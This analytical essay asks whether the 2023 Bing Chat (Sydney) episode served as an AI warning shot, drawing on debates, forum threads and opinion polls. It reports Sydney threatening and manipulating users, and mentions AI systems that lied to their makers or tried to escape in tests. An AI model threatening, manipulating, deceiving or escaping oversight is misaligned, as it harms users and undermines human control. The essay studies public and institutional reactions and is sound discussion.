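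People disagreed from the start about whether the Bing episode was a warning shot. One blog post at the time was titled *Bing's threats are a warning shot*. But 80,000 Hours, in *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, thought Bing was not the kind of misaligned AI to worry about most. It thought the episode revealed a little about how careful large companies would be. The organisation advises people on careers that address problems such as AI risk, so it had no obvious reason to play the danger down. Karnofsky had answered the question with "yes and no".

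In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), Gwern argued that this kind of disagreement is unavoidable, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster. Anyone who doubts the danger can therefore say that engineers found a minor bug and patched it, which Gwern took to be Parakhin's attitude at Microsoft. People who promise to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot are therefore promising only to change their minds if something convinces them.

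Gwern also expects early warning shots to look silly, because a weak system's attempts to deceive or threaten people will be clumsy. In the comments on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Gwern quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had been playing hide-and-seek with his children, aged five and three. They tried to trick him about where his daughter was hiding, but he could hear her whispering the plan. Ng concluded that if AI ever learned to deceive people deliberately, people would see it coming well in advance. Gwern replies that adults find such things funny because children almost always grow up into normal, moral people, and that nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about AI.

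Repetition makes the problem worse. Engineers use the phrase "normalization of deviance" for people getting used to faults that haven't yet caused an accident. Investigators of a plane crash often find many earlier faults that people had come to accept. People found Sydney's threats funny because it couldn't carry them out, and they made memes of them and set them to music. In August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". By then users had found Sydney-like characters in other companies' models, most strikingly in a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without the usual fine-tuning. Gwern thought the model had learned the character from the many Sydney conversations in its training text, and expected that this wouldn't alarm people either.

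Two people in the thread offered stricter definitions. One wrote that a dangerous AI has to be both misaligned and clever enough to do harm, and that because misalignment was already known, the warning shot would come when an AI showed it was clever enough. The other proposed counting only incidents that would have been lethal if the shooter hadn't missed. This test is less circular than Gwern's version, because people can at least ask whether only luck prevented the harm. Bing Chat fails it, since it had no means of carrying out its threats. But the test wouldn't end the argument, because people often disagree about how much luck was involved. Gwern gives the example of the Cold War, whose near misses some people take as proof of how close nuclear war came and others as proof that it was never going to happen.

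Another participant cited events that had provoked huge reactions, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the attacks of September 11. Gwern replied that these examples proved the point, because people pick out such events afterwards for the reaction they provoked and overlook worse ones that provoked none. Nobody died at Three Mile Island, and at least eight nuclear accidents have been more serious, many of which most people have never heard of. Gwern also considered the American response to September 11 wildly disproportionate and the invasion of Iraq insane.

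Nobody can know in advance which incident will count as a warning shot. That is a good reason not to wait for one, but it doesn't show that there will never be one. Three Mile Island turned many people against nuclear power, even though the reaction poorly matched the damage, and an AI incident could do the same.

### Whether early alarms help

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 with Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they say that warning shots may occur but advise against counting on them. They recall people arguing around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and the response has been "a collective shrug". People could easily excuse each case because the behavior occurred only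 some of the time, the experiment was contrived, or the model might have been playing a role.

They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster. They think a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt that gave people time to stop it, so the disaster would have to come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that they needed to quickly build an AI that could defend against pandemics.

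Yudkowsky and Soares think a shock mainly helps people who already have a plan. Before COVID, some experts had warned that research making viruses more dangerous could cause a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance should have been enough to ban the riskiest work. That work continued largely unchecked as of August 2025. By contrast, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, but only if enough of them were ready beforehand. The size of a reaction may depend less on the event than on whether people are ready to use it, which explains Gwern's examples better than Gwern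 does.

On another page of the website, *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that speaking up early can backfire. They named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. They say the first person to raise an alarm about AI is always the most easily alarmed, and does so too early. Others correctly dismiss the alarm, and then find it hard to take the same concern seriously when the technology has improved. The page lists Bing Chat's writing about deadly viruses and nuclear codes among the warning signs that had no effect.

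In Grace's model, someone like Ratios who is the first to panic makes it easier for the next person to do so, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the Lemoine effect, that person makes it harder. Both can happen, and which one does probably depends largely on whether the early speaker's claims hold up. Ratios was right about GPT-4 but wrong about how close superintelligence was. We can learn little from Lemoine's case about which effect is stronger, because whether a chatbot has feelings is a different question from whether it is dangerous.

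A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been wrong and that there had been a fire alarm. The commenter said that in 2017 they would never have predicted how mainstream worry about AI would become. Someone warned in reply that the concern might last only about a year, and that if dangerous AGI then arrived two to four years later, people might dismiss it as a stale problem from 2023. Someone else thought concern would more likely keep growing as companies released more powerful systems. Commenters then discussed COVID, where public concern had fallen much faster than the danger.

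The commenter had a point about how far opinion had moved, and the change counts against Yudkowsky's picture of people sitting in the smoke until it is too late. But Yudkowsky had allowed in 2017 that opinion might shift. He ruled out only a sign that everybody recognised, and the commenter didn't say what the sign had been. AISafety.info notes that some people saw ChatGPT's release as something like a fire alarm, while Ratios had chosen Bing Chat. If people who believe the alarm has rung can't agree on which event it was, concern probably spread gradually, as Grace describes.

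### An earlier call to pull the alarm

Earlier AI advances had also prompted talk of a fire alarm. In April 2022, ten months before Ratios's post, another LessWrong user published *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. The post was addressed to leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. A week of new papers, including one on Google's language model PaLM, had convinced the user that the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years was above 30%. The user asked who could pull the alarm, suggested Karnofsky, and assured readers that a false alarm would not damage their credibility.

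Readers disagreed about what the papers meant. One already expected AGI within about 15 years and wasn't surprised. Another wondered whether the papers had just clustered before a conference, and a third thought the post hadn't justified its claims. Even sympathetic readers objected that the post contained no plan, and one feared that a successful alarm would lead governments to pass hasty, badly aimed laws. The user soon withdrew the call, described the post as rash, and told readers to adjust their opinion of the user's judgement accordingly.

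## Whether Bing Chat changed public and elite opinion

Within days, some people were predicting that Bing Chat would change how the public thought about AI. The self-described layman who commented on *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* thought most people still knew almost nothing about AI, but expected that to change because Sydney had "scared the hell out of the media". The commenter believed that journalists had never properly used ChatGPT, and that three days with Bing Chat had given them the shock the commenter had felt in November. The commenter expected them to write even more dramatically than usual and the public to finally pay attention, and thought things could become "significantly more chaotic".

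People on the Effective Altruism Forum were less sure that the attention would help. One passed on the view that the chatbot was a great lesson because it couldn't do much harm, but it threatened and manipulated people in ways that made it easy to imagine a stronger system doing worse. Another saw Bing at the top of several newspapers and concluded that the public might be open to the idea that AI was harmful overall. But someone else expected at least some people to remember the episode as a solved problem: "They shut that down, nothing to worry about". Many users found Sydney's outbursts cute, and fans were already asking for the character back.

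Unlike Ratios, one reader of Mowshowitz's roundup wanted as few people as possible to hear about the episode before Microsoft restricted access. The reader had planned to discuss the episode with friends but decided not to, because word might reach people who would believe the chatbot if it told them it was sentient.

### What became of the post

Ratios's post seems to have had no influence outside LessWrong. Searches for its exact title found no outside pages that cite it. It did reasonably well on LessWrong, where a bot left a comment asking whether it would finish in the top fifty of the site's annual review. According to *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars for 86 Cents*, the bot comments on posts that reach 100 karma, the site's score for readers' votes, and opens a prediction market on each one with a starting probability of 14%.

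Ratios's post was not ranked in LessWrong's review of 2023. Users wrote 6,264 posts that year, and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* ranks a little over 200 of them, based on votes from 408 people. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* says a post needed two positive votes to enter the discussion and at least one written review to reach the final vote, so Ratios's post apparently fell short at one of those stages. Two other posts about the incident were ranked, Hubinger's collection of screenshots at 65th and Mowshowitz's roundup at 194th.

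The review measures what committed users still valued almost two years later, so it could miss readers whom the post persuaded in February 2023. But nothing connects the post to anything that journalists, politicians or companies did afterwards. Any effect Bing Chat had on opinion came from the chatbot and the news coverage rather than from the post.

### Polls before and after

The first poll published after Bing Chat launched was conducted before the launch, so Bing Chat cannot explain the rise in concern it found. Monmouth University (2023) telephoned 805 people between 26 and 30 January. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, notes that Monmouth released the results on 15 February, in the middle of the Sydney coverage. The poll found that 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence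 of the human race", up from 44% when Monmouth put the same question to 1,005 people in April 2015.

The poll also suggests that the public had already noticed AI. Six in ten respondents had heard of products such as ChatGPT, and 35% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, up from 12% in 2015. Those who had heard a lot were about as worried about human survival as those who had heard little or nothing, so one more week of news probably would not have changed many minds.

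Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) shows the clearest rise in concern after the launch. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In Pew's 2021 survey, 37% were more concerned, according to AI Impacts' regularly updated list, *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). The share was 38% in December 2022. It then rose to 52% in a survey of 11,201 adults conducted between 31 July and 6 August 2023. Pew's Alec Tyson told TechNewsWorld (2023) that the increase was "a notable shift in public opinion".

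Bing Chat launched during those eight months, but the details of the survey don't suggest that it caused the rise. If alarming stories about a chatbot had been the cause, concern should have risen most among people who followed the news. It rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. The comparison is rough, because some people moved from one group to the other during that time. Pew's question also doesn't separate worries about privacy or jobs from worries about a hostile machine.

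YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence…* (2023) reports how many Britons chose robots or AI when asked for up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in the early summer of 2023. No other cause rose over the last 15 months of that period, though far more people still chose nuclear war (55%). The article mentions ChatGPT and warnings from people in the field as background to the rise, but not Bing Chat.

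On 3 April, in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI…* (2023), 46% of 20,810 US adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". This was the most quoted figure of 2023, but it can't show a change in opinion because YouGov has no earlier result for the question. YouGov explains in a later article that the question was the last of three, and that one of the others asked about a six-month pause in AI development after giving respondents an argument for it. That may have raised the figure, although a smaller follow-up poll eight days later, with some of the questions changed, also found 46%. At least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people.

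It is also unclear what "concerned" means here, since a person may think extinction very unlikely and still be concerned because it would be so terrible. When polls ask about probability, the answers vary widely with the wording. AI Impacts lists a March 2023 poll by Public First in which the median respondent, choosing from six options, put the risk of extinction from AI within a hundred years at 1%. In a June poll by Rethink Priorities, the median for extinction by 2100 was 15%. Because the questions differed, the two medians don't show how much opinion changed between March and June.

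The two polls taken closest to the launch, one before and one after, show no rise in alarm. YouGov asked Americans on 27 January and again on 23 May 2023 whether AI programs that generate text were good or bad for society. According to AI Impacts, the share answering "good" rose from 13% to 19%, while the share answering "bad" fell from 36% to 34%. Opinion of such programs, which include Bing Chat, had thus improved slightly three months after the launch. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Sydney turned the public against chatbots, though people could still have become more afraid of future AI.

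### Too many causes in six months

Even a sharp rise in concern would be hard to attribute to Bing Chat, because other major AI events happened at about the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Microsoft launched Bing Chat on 7 February 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced in early May that he had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the heads of the leading AI companies joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

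Pew's second survey came after all of these events, and YouGov's 46% came less than two weeks after the pause letter. A poll in early March that repeated Monmouth's question would have helped to separate Bing Chat's effect on opinion from the effects of later events, but not from the effect of ChatGPT, which was still gaining users.

The extinction statement suggests how much a single event can change public opinion. Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 Americans in mid-April how much they worried in daily life about the harm AI might do, and asked a new sample of about the same size in early June, a few days after the statement. According to AI Impacts's figures, the share who worried at least a fair amount rose from 29% to 32%. The statement had famous signatories and said outright that AI might kill everyone. If it raised that share by about three points, Bing Chat telling a columnist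 to leave his wife probably did not raise it much more. A real effect of a point or two could also go undetected in any of these polls.

### Journalists and other writers

The layman's prediction did better with the press. Roose had preferred Bing to Google, but a week later he wrote that his conversation with Sydney had changed his mind. He no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such systems, and worried that they would learn to influence people and persuade them to do harmful things. Ezra Klein, a columnist at the same newspaper, discussed Roose's conversation later in February. He was more worried about the companies, which might use such a persuasive system to sell things for advertisers.

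On 21 February Roose appeared on The Ringer's podcast episode *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild and Why AI Could Be the Story of the Decade* (2023). The host said in his introduction that he was convinced AI would be one of the most important stories of its time. But he also mentioned medical licensing exams and IQ tests, so he was reacting to what chatbots could do as well as to how Bing Chat had behaved.

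Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, was the writer who came closest to Ratios's position. In *I am Bing, and I am evil*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argued that more people should start panicking because of Sydney. He thought Sydney was plainly unsafe, though not capable enough to be a global threat, and that Microsoft didn't care. He expected the same carelessness with stronger systems. He took the climate movement as his model. Someone convinced of the danger in 1970 could have listed many reasons why countries would never cooperate, but he argued that the right response was activism, with detailed plans to come later. He thought restrictions were feasible because only a handful of companies could afford to build the most advanced systems, much as only a few countries had nuclear weapons.

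Hoel signed a petition asking Microsoft to unplug Bing Chat. The petition argued that if nobody would turn off this AI, people were becoming less likely to ever turn one off. Hoel granted that the petition might be overblown, but thought early activism usually was. On 6 March he discussed two of his recent essays on AI with the economist Russ Roberts on EconTalk (2023). Hoel's essay came out on 16 February, a day before Ratios's post, so none of this was the respectability cascade that Ratios had hoped to start. The two probably just reacted to the same news.

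Many others criticised Microsoft without concluding that AI threatened humanity. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Bing Chat Is the Most Important Failure in AI History*, AI ethicists, safety researchers, AI scientists and technology journalists had never before agreed so broadly. They all thought, for different reasons, that Microsoft had released the product before it was ready. In Tom's Guide's *AI expert sounds alarm on Bing ChatGPT*, the expert recommended "digital health warnings". Some of those most worried about AI, including Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours, did not think Bing Chat itself was very dangerous.

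The link to politicians is weaker. YouGov's British article reports that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, was responding to the extinction statement when he said that he wanted to reassure people who had read that AI posed an existential risk. That statement named no product, and the pause letter, which used GPT-4 as its threshold, did not mention Bing Chat either. Bing Chat may still have made some of the signatories more willing to sign.

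### Whether the scare would have come anyway

People who work on AI safety have mostly credited ChatGPT with changing opinion. One researcher, then at OpenAI, argued that the more seriously people take AGI, the more seriously they take the risks of AI, so governments could not have become interested in regulation until ChatGPT appeared. If that is right, Bing Chat's abilities should have affected people more than its threats did. Hinton fits this pattern, since he became more worried when he came to think that AGI might be closer.

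In a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's record, one participant called ChatGPT by far the best thing to happen to the discussion of existential risk in years, because it made AI real to people and failed in instructive ways. Someone asked whether Microsoft deserved even more praise, since Sydney had failed more spectacularly. The participant disagreed, arguing that people could blame Sydney's failures on Microsoft's obvious rush, whereas a company that seems to be trying hard and still fails is more worrying. The participant added that ChatGPT appeared to have far more users and that regular use shapes intuitions more than a few headlines do, but admitted to not having checked any of this with laypeople.

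Another argument in the same discussion, which applies to every early release, was that an event can cause something that would have happened anyway. If OpenAI had held back GPT-4 and the whole industry had moved more slowly, some later system would still have frightened the public, perhaps at the same stage of the technology's development. In that case the early release sped up the race between companies without adding to public concern. A reply accepted this framing but argued that the timing mattered. Google was probably only about six months from releasing something similar, and if the new systems had arrived slowly, people might have got used to each one in turn. ChatGPT, Bing Chat and GPT-4 came so close together that people noticed how fast things were moving.

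As the reply suggests, Bing Chat was most plausibly one of several shocks that together had more effect than any would have had alone. Pew's figures fit this, because concern was still flat a few weeks after ChatGPT came out and rose only during the following months. But the figures would look the same if ChatGPT had simply needed time to spread. The effect on individuals is sometimes easier to judge. The newcomer whom Bing Chat pushed into AI safety expected to have got there anyway, so Bing Chat only brought forward a change that was already likely.

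### Whether the companies slowed down

Any slowdown was brief. Microsoft loosened its cap on conversations over the spring and dropped its waiting list at the beginning of May. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude on the same day in March. Google, which had announced its chatbot Bard the day before Bing Chat launched, opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. None of the leading laboratories stopped training in response to the pause letter.

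One person on the Effective Altruism Forum had expected the launch to encourage Google to move faster and to bring more investors into the field. Both things happened, though ChatGPT had already started them. Sydney may also have led companies to test later chatbots more carefully, but that would be hard to see from outside. The newcomer to AI safety complained that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had explained what went wrong, and thought Bing Chat would have been a very useful case for researchers to study.

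### Opinion since 2023

Concern about extinction fell at first, although it should have stayed high or kept rising if Bing Chat and the events around it had set off a lasting alarm. When YouGov repeated its question on 20 November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned, down from 46% in April. According to YouGov (2025), the figure was 37% in March 2025 and back to 43% that June. The share of Americans expecting AI to affect society negatively also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, but by then Sydney had been out of the headlines for two years.

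Trust in AI was falling too. In June 2025 YouGov found that half of Americans had little or no trust in AI to give accurate information, up from 43% in March, and that 67% had little or no trust in it to make ethical decisions.

Few people treat extinction as an urgent danger, however. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters surveyed thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of those two issues.

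People who still talk about Sydney tend to treat it as history. In *Notes from Bing Chat*, Willison (2024) looked back on the episode with Benj Edwards, an Ars Technica journalist who had covered it, and called it "Our First Encounter With Manipulative AI". Yudkowsky and Soares mention it as a warning that people ignored.
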